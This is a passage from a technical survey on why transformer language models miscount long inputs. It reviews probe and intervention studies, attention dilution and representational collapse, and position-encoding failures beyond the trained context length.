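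The bend doesn't mean that the model's code fails after 10, because Qwen still gave the right answer for 75% of the 12-item and 85% of the 14-item lists of common words, and for 90% of the 15-item lists of random strings. Its later layers must therefore use differences that the probe missed. Lists of this length are common in ordinary text, so the model's training range almost certainly extended beyond 10, the limit of the probe's range.

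The number 10 may still matter because it is also the first number with two digits, and Qwen writes each digit as a separate token. Close to the output, the states for 10 to 15 all have to produce the same next token, "1". Fitting a probe on lists of 3 to 7 items would show how much this contributes. If the readings levelled off near 7, extrapolation would be the cause, but if they kept rising to 10, the change to two digits would be the more likely cause.

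A similar control would help interpret Dai and Fan's slopes. They trained their probes on lengths up to each model's capacity, so each probe's training range ends exactly where the model begins to fail. They could fit a probe on the first half of that range and test it on the second half, where the model still counts correctly. If the slope dropped to 0.4 there too, the drop past the boundary would be weak evidence about the model.

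Another of Dai and Fan's probes avoids this problem. They ran each model on a string more than 25% longer than its capacity and fitted a probe to the running count at every letter, including those past the boundary. On letters left out of the fit, R² was between 0.93 and 0.99. So the states seem to stay in order after the model has lost count, although a high R² over the whole string could hide a loss of precision near the end.

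In a string of identical letters, the count rises in step with the position, so a probe that seems to detect the count may only be detecting position. To separate the two, Dai and Fan placed the target letter among others and varied its count and the total length independently. Probes could recover both, in nearly perpendicular directions, but the best probe for the count was exactly right on only 19 to 29% of strings and within one on 43 to 86%. Probes fitted on uniform strings didn't work on the mixed ones, which suggests that they had been detecting length at least in part.

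### Editing the running count

As described earlier, Dai and Fan's edits at the last token had almost no effect on the answer, but their edits at the letters themselves had more. For each letter, they took the part of the state that varies with the count and replaced it with the same part from a letter up to eight places earlier or later. In three of the six models, edits from the middle layers onward moved the answer in the direction of the shift, by 0.20 to 0.52 per place. At the most responsive layer in each of these models, random edits of the same size either had almost no effect or moved the answer the other way.

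Past the boundary, the effect fell to at most 0.1 per place in every model. In Gemma-4-26b, random edits now changed the answer strongly, so the answer had become sensitive to disturbances in general but no longer followed the count. These edits used states the model had produced, so they don't depend on extending a straight line beyond the lengths where it fits.

Another edit comes close to directly testing whether unfamiliar states cause the failure. On strings past the boundary, Dai and Fan compressed the running count so that the last letter had the state for the highest count the model could handle. If the readout failed only because the original states were unfamiliar, the model should now answer with that lower count. Gemma did, but the other models did not recover. Gemma's result is consistent with a failure caused by unfamiliar states. The other results are harder to interpret, since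 three of those models had not responded to edits of the running count even below the boundary.

Dai and Fan also tested whether a model continues from a stored count when more letters follow. They replaced the states of the last eight letters in one string with those from a string of a different length, then added letters that neither run had contained. Suppose the original string has 20 letters, the other has 30, and five more follow. A model that recounts the text will answer 25, and one that continues from the inserted state will answer 35. gpt-oss-20b gave the answer expected from the inserted state in 10 of 13 trials. With slightly different settings, gpt-oss-120b did the same in 7 of 18 trials and Gemma in 9 of 20.

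These results fit an internal counter that updates with every item. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) identifies such a counter, and according to Dai and Fan, it relies partly on the separators between items as a shortcut. Gemma's counter doesn't seem fully independent of position. The model's answers were exact whenever the inserted count was no larger than the original string's count, and off by one or more when the inserted count was larger.

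Dai and Fan also used this method to transfer a state that involves no counting. They gave Gemma three to five objects in named places, followed by a series of swaps. It always located an object correctly after one swap, and 88 to 94% of the time after two, but only 40 to 75% after three or four. It still reported the last swap correctly every time, so it had not lost access to the text. When they inserted states from a history with a different first swap, 28 to 59% of the answers about affected objects matched the inserted history, compared with 13 to 39% when they wrote the original states back in. The transfer was far from complete, but it suggests that they moved more than a number.

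### A readable count and a wrong answer

In Dai and Fan's long strings, the signal for the count weakens as the model fails. Several other studies found a clear signal even when the model's answer was wrong. Ait Hou and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-32B on lists of common words show the contrast. Their probe for this task was trained on examples of every length.

| Items in the list | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
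|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer correct | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |
| Probe's reading correct | 93% | 85% | 75% | 85% | 88% | 93% |

Qwen usually answered 12 for a list of 11 items. It also did much worse on lists of 13 items than on lists of 14, which wouldn't happen if its code for the count simply became less precise with length. Other models failed differently on the same lists. Llama's answers were usually too low, while OLMo's errors clustered on a few mid-sized numbers. All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, even though each string took about four times as many tokens, so splitting words into more tokens wasn't the cause of the errors.

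In all seven models, a probe recovered the true length in at least 85% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. A second probe, which Ait Hou and colleagues fitted to the numbers the models gave, recovered the wrong answer in only 40 to 76% of these cases. Position remains a possible confound, because most common words are a single token, so longer lists also have more tokens.

Researchers often use the logit lens to find the layer where the wrong answer appears. It applies the model's output matrix to the activations of an earlier layer. On the odd-length lists that Qwen and Gemma 2-27B got wrong, the correct second digit scored higher under the logit lens in the middle layers and the wrong one scored higher only near the end, so something in the late layers seems to change the answer.

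In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) traced this change to particular layers. Five small Llama and Qwen models had to count ten repetitions of the word "apple", separated by spaces. Three failed, with Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answering 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answering 14. In Llama-3.2-1B, a linear probe predicted the number of words with an R² above 0.99 from the first layer on. The logit lens gave 12 before the MLP in layer 14 of 16, and 8 after it. Venkatesh concludes that a late MLP overwrites a correctly encoded count.

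The evidence from Llama-3.2-1B doesn't fully support this conclusion. The logit lens gave 12 before that MLP for every list of 8 to 15 words, so for a list of ten the MLP replaced one wrong answer with another. Switching the MLP off didn't correct any of the errors. The probe used only 13 prompts, and each additional word made the prompt one token longer, so the probe may have measured prompt length rather than the count.

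The evidence from Llama-3.2-3B is stronger. Venkatesh replaced the layer-26 MLP's output with its average output on lists of different words. Given lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 repeated words, the model answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. Each answer was within one of the true count, so information about the count had reached the late layers, and the MLP's usual output was keeping the model from using it. The model also answered correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the ten words.

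The same pattern appears when models count the letters in a word. According to Venkatesh's summary, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) used probes and the logit lens on Llama and Qwen models and found that the correct count appears early but later layers suppress it. Dai and Fan attribute the suppression in that study to the final MLPs.

If one late layer were hiding a finished answer, weakening that layer should reveal it. Ait Hou and colleagues tried this by reversing the output of a late MLP at half strength. Among the odd-length lists that the models got wrong, this corrected about 20% in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2-27B, which makes the same kind of error. In Qwen, it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Moving Gemma's state from the average for the wrong length towards the average for the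 right one corrected 28% of its errors, but reduced accuracy from 100% to 35% on lists it had got right. Neither intervention showed that a single faulty layer was hiding the correct answer.

### The angle between the count and the digits

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) proposes a geometric reason why a count that a probe can read from a model's activations might not affect the model's answer. Each row of the output matrix determines one token's score, which is high when the final activation points along that row. In models from the Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral families, the direction along which a probe read the count was nearly perpendicular to the rows for the digits, with cosines no larger than 0.032. Changing the count along this direction would therefore barely change the digits' scores.

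Such an angle is not unusual, however. In the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Qwen3-8B, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and Garcia describes the measured angles as indistinguishable from random ones. An early layer also doesn't have to represent the count in the output's format, because later layers can convert it. Claude's boundary heads do something similar when they rotate the count's curve to align it with the line widths.

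Garcia tested several repairs on Qwen3-8B, using questions such as how many cats a passage mentions when it also mentions dogs. The easiest test compares only the model's scores for the nine digits, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. A harder test compares the scores for all 152,000 tokens, and the hardest lets the model write its answer freely.

| Change to the model | Best of nine digits | Best of all tokens | Free answer |
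|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Retrain the nine digit rows | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Train small additions to the attention layers | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |
| Put the probe's reading into the digit scores | 98.7% | not measured | 72.4% |

Retraining the digit rows helped when the test examined only the next token, but the model still never gave the right answer when answering freely, which suggests that the angle is not the whole problem. Training additions to the query and value matrices in the attention layers worked much better, with free-answer accuracy between 71.5% and 89% in five training runs. These matrices affect where a position attends and what information it receives.

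The successful repair is also evidence that the angle did not cause the failure. After the attention training, the count direction in an early layer was no closer to the digit rows than before (the average cosine was 0.009 before training and 0.007 after), so a model can apparently answer correctly with this angle unchanged. More likely, the count never reached the final token in a usable form. Garcia selected the tokens that name the objects to be counted and probed their average state, whereas the unmodified model has to find those tokens itself and combine their information. The training may also have taught the model a new way to count instead of giving it access to a count it already had.

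Dai and Fan's experiments also make a fault in the output matrix unlikely. In their six models, the directions that carry the answer in the last layer are the same whether the model counts letters, copies a number or looks one up in a short list. Removing these directions destroyed most answers in all three tasks. Since counting shares these directions with copying and retrieval, the fault must lie in what reaches them. Models that process images may have a related problem. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that their intermediate representations can match the true number of objects better than their final answers do.

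### Whether the trained range is to blame

The lists of up to 15 items, the ten apples and the small numbers of cats all involve counts that must be common in the training data. These experiments show that a model can fail to output the correct count even when the count is a familiar one, so a wrong answer on a longer input doesn't by itself show that the representation has broken down. But the experiments don't show whether the representation would remain intact outside the trained range, because they only tested counts within it.

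It is unknown whether the boundary for the longer strings lies inside or beyond the trained range. All the boundaries fall far inside the context window, so unfamiliar position IDs are probably not the cause. Numbers above 50 and lists of more than 50 items are surely common in the training text, but passages that require an exact count of 50 identical letters may be rare. Experiments on small models with a known training range can show where the boundary lies relative to that range for those models, but not for the ones Dai and Fan tested.

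Changing the letters and separators indirectly tests whether a model lacks a usable code for counts above a certain number. If it does, it should fail at that number however the items look. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters and only to 19 when section signs (§) did. The open model gpt-oss-120b counted to 48 with "a" and to 122 with "aa". Across 16 models and 11 such variations, Dai and Fan found that differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and differences in the form of the string for 6%. Among the six open models, whose capacities are closer together, the shares were 39% and 30%.

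A general code for number that ends at a fixed value does not easily explain these shifts. They would fit a separate code for each kind of string, or a counter that updates less reliably with unfamiliar separators. The mixed strings point to a similar conclusion. When Dai and Fan placed the target letter among others, the six models answered correctly only 10 to 48% of the time, even though the counts were far below those they could handle in uniform strings.

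## How averaging over more tokens brings states closer together

To count one letter among others, a transformer has to combine information from the whole string, and its attention heads do this by averaging. Each extra token takes some of the weight in the average, which reduces the influence of the others. This cause of collapse follows from the architecture, so we can calculate how quickly the states move closer together as the string gets longer.

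### A count stored as a fraction

Suppose a head gives the same weight, 1/n, to each of the n tokens in a string, and k of them are the target letter. If one component of the value vector is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token, the head's output in that component is

(1/n)·(1 + 1 + … + 1) = k/n.

At a fixed length, neighbouring counts therefore differ by 1/n. The gap is 0.02 for 50 tokens and 0.002 for 500.

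Whether 0.002 is too small depends partly on the number format. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, its values are 1/256 apart, or about 0.0039. The gap between counts is five times this spacing at n = 50 but only half of it at n = 500, so the 250 counts from 250 to 499 round to only 128 values. The other common 16-bit format, float16, has spacing eight times finer and would keep the counts distinct up to a length of about 2,000.

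Rounding is less likely to merge smaller fractions at first, because floating-point values lie closer together near zero. In bfloat16, 3/500 and 4/500 are easy to tell apart. But the layer then adds the head's output to the residual stream. If the component that receives the fraction already holds a 1, the sums are 1.006 and 1.008, and bfloat16 rounds both to 1.0078. A network could avoid this by spreading the count over many components or by reserving one for it, so the limit applies to this simple code rather than to the whole vector.

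An average also leaves out the length. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) proves that a transformer cannot distinguish "10" from "1100" if it has no position signal and no causal mask, the rule that stops each position from attending to later ones. With a position signal or a mask, a network can estimate the length n and multiply the average by it to get the count. But a network trained only on strings of 50 tokens might learn to always multiply by 50. On strings of 100 tokens, it would then output half the true count, even though the states for different counts were still distinct.

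### Picking out one token

Other tasks require a head to select a single token. The head computes a score sᵢ for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights by dividing each e^sᵢ by the sum of them all. If one token scores Δ higher than the other n − 1, which all score the same, its weight is

a = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1).

For an advantage of Δ = 5, the weight is 0.75 at length n = 50, 0.23 at n = 500 and 0.03 at n = 5,000. To keep the weight at 0.75, Δ would have to grow by about 2.3 each time the length increased tenfold.

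Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this dilution, which they call dispersion, must eventually happen in any softmax head that attends to the whole input. If all the scores lie within a range of width δ, no weight can exceed e^δ/n for an input of n tokens. A finite vocabulary keeps the scores within a fixed range, because there are only finitely many input vectors, every layer is a continuous function, and averaging bounded vectors gives a bounded vector. The proof does not cover hard attention, which takes only the highest-scoring token, or heads that see only a window of recent tokens.

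How soon dispersion matters depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B and 7B on about 4,000 tokens of code and found an average δ of 5.7 and 5.8, respectively. At that length, a head with a δ of 5.7 can put at most 7% of its weight on any one token. But the largest δ in Gemma 2B was 14.8, which allows a weight above 99% on one token. A model may need only a few heads like that, since the function of many heads doesn't require singling out one token.

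The team also trained a small network with one attention head on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes, and the network had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. Its accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 81.3% on 256, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Guessing would give 10%. The attention weights became more even as the sets grew, but the task also became harder, because the two highest priorities are on average 0.06 apart among 16 items and only 0.00006 apart among 16,384.

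### When one more token makes no difference

Barbero and colleagues extend the argument from single weights to whole states. They compare a string with a copy in which the last token appears once more. The extra token receives a weight of roughly 1/n, and the other weights hardly change, so the last positions of the two strings receive nearly the same average. The next layer then starts from nearly identical inputs, and the same happens at each later layer. As the strings get longer, the two final states become arbitrarily close, which Barbero and colleagues call representational collapse. Once the difference falls below the precision of the number format, the model must give both strings the same answer, so if the task is to count tokens, it gets at least one of the strings wrong.

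The proof requires the two strings to end in the same token, because the residual stream would otherwise preserve the difference. The token vectors must also be bounded, and the influence of position must fade to zero with distance. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that rotary encoding may not always meet this last condition. But they found the same convergence in untrained one-layer networks, both with several kinds of position encoding and with no position encoding.

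They then measured distances between states in Gemma 7B, evidence that Dai and Fan's probes could not provide. The model had to count the 1s in strings that differed by a single 1. At about 50 digits, the difference between the final states was close to the limit of machine precision. With random digits in place of the repeated 1s, the states stayed apart at longer lengths, but the difference still shrank as length increased. In a copying task, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states well separated.

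Commas can also help for other reasons. In Venkatesh's experiment, they enabled Llama-3.2-3B to count ten repeated words correctly, even though neighbouring states should still be far apart at that length.

Barbero and colleagues also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long run of ones that ended in a zero. At about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". It did better when the zero came first. They explain this by noting that information from an early token can reach the final position through every token in between, so it has more routes through the network than information from a late token. A hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably. If the hint came after the digits, it could not have changed their states, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the information about the zero must still have been available and the model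 had failed to use it without the hint.

### Outputs that cluster around their average

Dilution also changes what the rest of the network receives. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, show that a head's outputs vary less from one input to the next as the inputs get longer. For a fixed query, one component of the output is

o = Σ e^sᵢ vᵢ / Σ e^sᵢ.

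Dividing the numerator and denominator of o by the length N turns both into averages over N tokens. If the tokens are independent draws from a finite vocabulary, each average approaches a constant, with fluctuations that shrink as 1/√N. The fluctuations of o shrink at the same rate, so its variance falls as 1/N. With equal weights, the variance is exactly σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of a single value. Increasing the length from 16 to 16,384 tokens therefore reduces the standard deviation of o by a factor of 32.

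Li and colleagues prove the result differently and also assume that the values average to zero. Their proof cancels the products of values from different tokens, which is not strictly valid when the weights depend on those tokens. The same conclusion follows from the two averages without the assumption or the cancellation.

Real text breaks the assumption of independence, so Li and colleagues measured the effect in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B. For random tokens without position encoding, the standard deviation of one output component fell roughly as 1/√N. The standard deviation also fell clearly for ordinary sentences with position encoding. Such sentences resemble Llama's training text, so falling variance alone does not make a model fail. It becomes a problem when the later layers have learned only from short inputs.

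Those later layers then face two difficulties. Outputs for different inputs lie closer together, and the output vectors fall in a region unfamiliar from training, because their components vary less around a mean that has drifted. Layer normalization directly after attention addresses the unfamiliarity by giving each vector a standard mean and size, but it does not undo the crowding. Li and colleagues found that each component still varied less and less across inputs.

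### What the remedies reveal about the cause

Li and colleagues tested this normalization in a one-layer, one-head network with no residual connection or other normalization. Besides the highest-priority task, they used a lookup task, in which each item pairs a different key with one of 64 values and the network must return the value for a given key. The lookup task is a cleaner test of dilution because extra items do not bring the correct answer closer to a runner-up the way extra priorities do. They also tried the adaptive temperature of Veličković and colleagues, which divides all scores by a number θ. When the weights are too evenly spread, the method sets θ below 1, which widens the differences between scores.

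The table shows the accuracy on lookup, averaged over 100 training runs.

| Network | 4,096 items | 8,192 items | 16,384 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on up to 16 items | 38.7% | 26.5% | 17.8% |
| … with adaptive temperature | 38.6% | 27.3% | 20.8% |
| … with normalization | 44.1% | 32.3% | 22.4% |
| … with both | 44.5% | 33.4% | 27.7% |
| Trained on up to 256 items | 93.5% | 87.7% | 77.8% |
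| … with normalization | 95.0% | 90.4% | 82.6% |

Normalization raises accuracy by about five percentage points for the networks trained on short lists, so the unfamiliar mean and size of the vectors cause some of the errors, but probably not most of them. This gain may understate their effect, because normalization reduced the shift in mean and size without removing it.

Longer training lists help far more, although the softmax function is the same. The formula for a single token's weight suggests why. To put 90% of the weight on the right item, a head needs an advantage of 4.9 among 16 items and 7.7 among 256. A network trained on 16 items gains little from learning a larger advantage than 16 items require. If both networks reach 90% at their longest training length, their weight on the right item falls to about 12% on lists 64 times as long. The accuracies measured at that ratio are fairly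 close to each other: 67.6% for the network trained on 16 items and tested on 1,024, and 77.8% for the one trained on 256 and tested on 16,384. Dilution is thus a property of the architecture, but training influences the length at which it causes errors.

Adaptive temperature gave mixed results. In Li and colleagues' networks, it raised accuracy on the highest-priority task from 44.2% to 54.2% at 4,096 items but made no difference to lookup at that length. In the original experiment by Veličković and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items. Sharper weights help only if the right item has the highest score, and on large sets it sometimes doesn't.

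Veličković and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2B on thirty algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, and adaptive temperature improved results on nearly all of them. Applying it only after training did not work well, so the model had to learn to use it. The improvement may therefore come from a different learned solution as well as from less dispersion.

Some earlier methods instead multiply the attention scores by log n. If a token's score exceeds the others by 5 at n = 50, it then exceeds them by 7.9 at n = 500, and the token's weight rises from 0.75 to 0.85. Without the scaling, its weight would fall to 0.23.

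These temperature changes can't help a head that counts by averaging evenly, because equal scores remain equal after any rescaling and the output is still k/n. Normalization doesn't widen the gap either. If the head's output is k/n times a fixed vector, rescaling it to a standard size removes the count. The partial success of these remedies is therefore evidence about selecting a token and has little bearing on counting.

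### Counting with a large vocabulary

The k/n calculation assumed that the target letter had its own component. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the vocabulary has more tokens (m) than the model's vectors have dimensions (d). If d is at least m, every token can have a direction perpendicular to all the others. A single head can then average the string into a histogram, and an MLP can read any token's count from it.

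If m is larger than d, some directions must overlap, so tokens contribute to one another's readings. With 64 dimensions and at least 128 distinct tokens, at least one pair of tokens has directions whose cosine is at least 0.089 in absolute value. In a string with 25 copies of each token in that pair, the overlap shifts a simple reading of either count by 2.2. With 250 copies of each, the shift is 22. The relative error is the same, but the larger absolute error makes the exact count harder to recover from the longer string.

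A head can avoid the overlap by attending only to copies of the token it has to count. If there are c copies, each receives a weight of 1/c, and a marker on the last token carries that weight into the output as the code for the count. The codes for c and c + 1 differ by 1/(c(c + 1)), which is about 0.0004 when c is 50 and 0.000004 when c is 500.

The MLP must turn 1/c back into c. It computes a piecewise linear function, and Yehudai and colleagues prove that this function needs a new piece at least every three counts or so, so the MLP's width must grow in proportion to the length of the longest string. Although the formula 1/c extends to any count, the pieces learned for counts up to 50 do not determine the pieces for 51 to 500.

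The proofs for deeper networks are less specific. They show that as the vocabulary and length grow, the network's output must become more sensitive to small differences in its input, which requires larger weights.

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions to report how often each token occurred. Errors grew with the vocabulary until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Models with more dimensions, layers or heads reached this point at a larger vocabulary size. The paper describes a sharp transition where the vocabulary size exceeds the number of dimensions, but it describes these results as a steady decline.

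To test length generalization, the team trained models on strings of exactly 50 tokens with a vocabulary of 32, then tested them on strings of up to 400 tokens. The error rose steeply as soon as the strings exceeded 50 tokens. This does not show that the states collapsed, because the models used a separate learned vector for each position, and the vectors past position 50 were untrained. Also, since every training string had the same length, a model could have learned to multiply the averages by 50, as in the earlier example.

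The team also gave four pretrained models of 2 to 4 billion parameters lists of 5 to 30 numbers and asked how many times one of the numbers occurred. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the lists grew, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 made far smaller errors. Yehudai and colleagues see the remaining upward trend in error as a limit of the architecture. But the lists contained at most eight different numbers, far fewer than the models' dimensions, and in a list of 30, one more occurrence still changes the fraction by 0.033. The prompt also stated the length of the list. The differences between the models are more likely due to training, and Yehudai and colleagues also point to the code, mathematics and synthetic logic data in Qwen's and Phi's training.

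### Errors that dilution does not predict

In Dai and Fan's tests, Claude Fable 5 gave the exact count at almost every length up to 317 letters and then failed within a narrow band. If dilution caused most counting errors, models would instead confuse a count with its neighbours, and the errors would grow gradually. With even averaging and constant noise, the length would have to grow about fivefold for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%, an even slower decline than in the linear code considered earlier. Dilution also doesn't explain errors of exactly 100.

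Rounding can produce sudden and regular errors. For example, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. But Qwen's preference for even answers appeared in lists of 11 to 15 items, where rounding should not matter and where Ait Hou and colleagues found, using probes, that the states had not merged.

Wrong answers that repeat a single number fit collapse better. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 answered 100 far more often than any other number when asked to count or add up ones. If the states for 150 and 160 have merged, the readout must give both the same answer, and 100 is a plausible default because it is a common round number. A model that only estimated the quantity could also do this, and Barbero and colleagues favour that explanation.

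A more direct test would hold the count fixed, for example at 10, and lengthen the string with other letters. Accuracy should fall if dilution causes the failure, but stay the same if the cause is a missing code for large counts. Chang and Bisk's selective counting task comes close to this test because it lengthened the strings but not the counts. Their best network without a position signal still scored 100%, but the strings had at most 100 letters, so dilution could still limit accuracy on longer ones.

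## Position signals outside the trained range

A longer string also puts tokens at positions that did not occur in training. The position signal may then break down, even if the network's representation of a count or bracket depth would still work.

### How a transformer marks positions

The simplest position encoding stores a learned vector for each position ID and adds it to the token's vector at the input. If training covers only positions 1 to 50, the vector for position 51 keeps its random starting values. Sinusoidal encoding instead computes each vector from sines and cosines of the position, so it can produce one for position 51, but the later layers were not trained on that vector.

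Rotary encoding, the usual choice in recent open-weight models, leaves the token's vector alone and acts on the attention scores. It splits the two vectors that a head compares, called the query and the key, into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) gives the speed of pair i, in radians per token, as

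θᵢ = Θ^(−2i/d),

where d is the number of dimensions in the head and Θ is a constant, typically between 10,000 and 1,000,000. Only the difference between the two rotations affects the score, so the network receives the distance between two tokens and not their absolute positions.

With d = 128 and Θ = 10,000, the fastest pair makes a full turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Training on 4,096-token sequences covers every angle of the fast pairs, but 18 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn, and the slowest turns only 27°. On longer texts these pairs reach new angles, just as a circular count code with a period of 100 enters the second half of its circle after 50.

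According to *Beyond Real* (2025), the slow pairs extrapolate poorly because their cosines, which were always positive in training, turn negative beyond the trained range. Its method adds a second set of attention scores that exposes these pairs to both signs during training. With this change, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises more slowly on texts beyond the supported length.

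A third method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens, so longer texts bring larger penalties. In a head whose penalty grows by 1/256 per token, the penalty is 8 for a token 2,048 places back and 32 for one 8,192 places back. A penalty of 32 reduces a token's weight to almost zero. Such a head attends mainly to the last few hundred tokens, however long the text is.

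Some transformers have no position encoding and can get position information only from the causal mask. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens so far, the first token receives a weight of 1/t at position t, and later layers can compute t from that token's contribution. Past the trained range, this weight falls below any value that occurred in training.

### Measuring the position signal inside a model

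Whatever encoding a model uses, its layers build up an internal position signal. To isolate it, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, ran about 32,000 texts of equal length through each model and averaged the activations h at each layer l and position t:

p(l, t) = (1/N) Σₛ hₛ(l, t),

where s numbers the N texts. The content differs from text to text and mostly averages out, which leaves what all texts have in common at position t. Dong and colleagues call this average the positional vector.

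Six versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, were trained further with a context window of 2,048 tokens. The versions differ in their position encoding and in whether each token attends to all earlier tokens or only to the most recent 80 or 512.

After the first layer, only about the first four tokens have distinct positional vectors. By the seventh layer, every position has its own, because the signal spreads from those first tokens. In the version with full attention and no position encoding, removing the position-specific part of the first four tokens from the attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to over 1,000. Doing the same to the following tokens, up to position 256, raised it only to 10.2.

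On texts of 8,192 tokens, only two of the six versions kept a stable perplexity, and their positional vectors also stayed close to those from the trained range. One had an 80-token window and no position encoding, and the other had a 512-token window and rotary encoding. In the other four, the positional vectors changed rapidly after position 2,048 and perplexity rose.

The distance that information can travel from the first tokens probably explains why a window of 80 worked without position encoding and a window of 512 did not. Information moves at most one window per layer, and TinyLlama has 22 layers. With a window of 80, the first tokens can influence positions only up to about 1,760. All later positions share the same positional vector, which already occurred in training. With a window of 512, that influence can reach past position 11,000, so positions after 2,048 can develop vectors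 that never occurred in training. The rotary version with a window of 512 has the same reach, so its stability must have another cause, perhaps that its heads never attend across more than 512 positions.

The ALiBi version also failed, although ALiBi was designed for texts longer than those in training. Dong and colleagues started every version from the same partly trained TinyLlama, which used rotary encoding, so a model trained with ALiBi from the start might do better.

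They also tested larger models at twice their context window, along with a TinyLlama that they trained from scratch without position encoding.

| Model | Window | Perplexity at the window | Perplexity at twice the window | Similarity of positional vectors | Attention to the first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8,192 | 6.7 | over 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.467 → 0.005 |
| Yi-9B | 4,096 | 7.1 | 102.6 | 0.24 | 0.68 → 0.056 |
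| TinyLlama, no encoding | 2,048 | 11.8 | 351.5 | 0.71 | 0.17 → 0.0006 |

The similarity column compares the positional vectors beyond the window with those inside it, where 1 would mean no change of direction. The last column compares attention inside the window with attention at 1.5 to 2 times the window's length. Language models usually place much of their attention on the first tokens, but this attention almost disappears beyond the window. The change in the positional vectors accompanies the failure in all three models, but its size does not predict how much perplexity rises, since Yi-9B has the lowest similarity and the smallest rise.

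A causal intervention gives stronger evidence. In the version with full attention and no position encoding, Dong and colleagues replaced the positional vectors at layer 4 while leaving the rest of each activation unchanged:

h′ = h − p(t) + α·p̂(t).

Here p̂ is the trained sequence of positional vectors, stretched over a longer text, and α is a factor slightly above 1. With a twofold stretch, position 4,000 receives roughly the vector that belongs to position 2,000. On 4,096 tokens from books, this repair reduced perplexity from over 1,000 to 15.6, compared with 11.9 for the unedited model at 2,048 tokens. At 8,192 tokens, it reduced perplexity only to 73.8, even with stronger settings, so it was less effective on longer text.

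Replacing a faulty representation with a sound one removed most of the failure, which is close to the test that would confirm the state-representation hypothesis. But the repaired representation encoded position. Averaging over texts largely removes a count or bracket depth that varies between them, so these measurements don't show what happens to such states. Position and count do overlap in a string of identical letters, where a network may calculate the count from the position.

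### Activations that leave their usual range

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mesa-Extrapolation*, looked at individual activation values instead of averages. They gave LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which has a 4,096-token window, an input of the word "hello" repeated 8,000 times. In the first 11 layers, most of the dimensions they plotted jumped visibly beyond the window. The jump disappeared with ReRoPE, a method that treats all distances above a fixed limit as equal to that limit, so no unseen rotary angle occurs.

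They also tried to predict failures from these values. For a few dimensions, they took the value at position 4,096 as a threshold and noted where longer inputs crossed it. With Dynamic NTK, which slows the rotations as the text grows, the values crossed the threshold at about 12,000 tokens, and the model's predictions began to get worse after about 11,000. In Vicuna-13B, the values crossed it at about 9,000 tokens, also near the point of failure. With ReRoPE, the values stayed within the threshold and the model kept working.

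The values therefore track the failure, but they may not cause it. Ma and colleagues looked for thresholds in the first 20 of 4,096 dimensions and found that not every dimension has one. They never edited the values directly, and ReRoPE changes the attention scores as well as the activations. They also proved that such a mechanism is possible, by choosing weights for which one activation at position t is

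o(t) = H + M/t − 1,

where M is the window length and H the threshold. The activation falls below H exactly when t exceeds M. This construction uses the 1/t weight of the first token, but training might not produce anything like it.

### Squeezing long texts into the trained range

Position interpolation tests the role of unseen angles more directly. It multiplies every position by C/C′, where C is the trained length and C′ is the new one. If C′ is twice C, token 8,000 gets the angles that token 4,000 had before scaling, and neighbouring tokens are half a step apart. The model did not see the resulting fractional positions in training, but they lie between positions it did see. Later variants mainly rescale the slow pairs, because the fast pairs already covered every angle in training.

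Dong and colleagues applied Dynamic NTK, which belongs to this family, to their rotary TinyLlama without further training. At 4,096 tokens, twice the trained length, perplexity on books fell from over 1,000 to 10.5, close to the 10.2 at the trained length. The positional vectors had stretched by a factor of 2.05. At 8,192 tokens, perplexity was 28.6. Most of the failure just past the window therefore comes from the position signal.

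*LeRoPE* (2026) narrows the cause further, to one band of frequencies in models that learn their own rotary frequencies. This band carries most of the position signal, and its contribution to the attention scores turns positive at distances beyond those in training. Interpolating this band alone prevented the sharp rise in perplexity about as well as a standard method that rescales different frequencies by different amounts.

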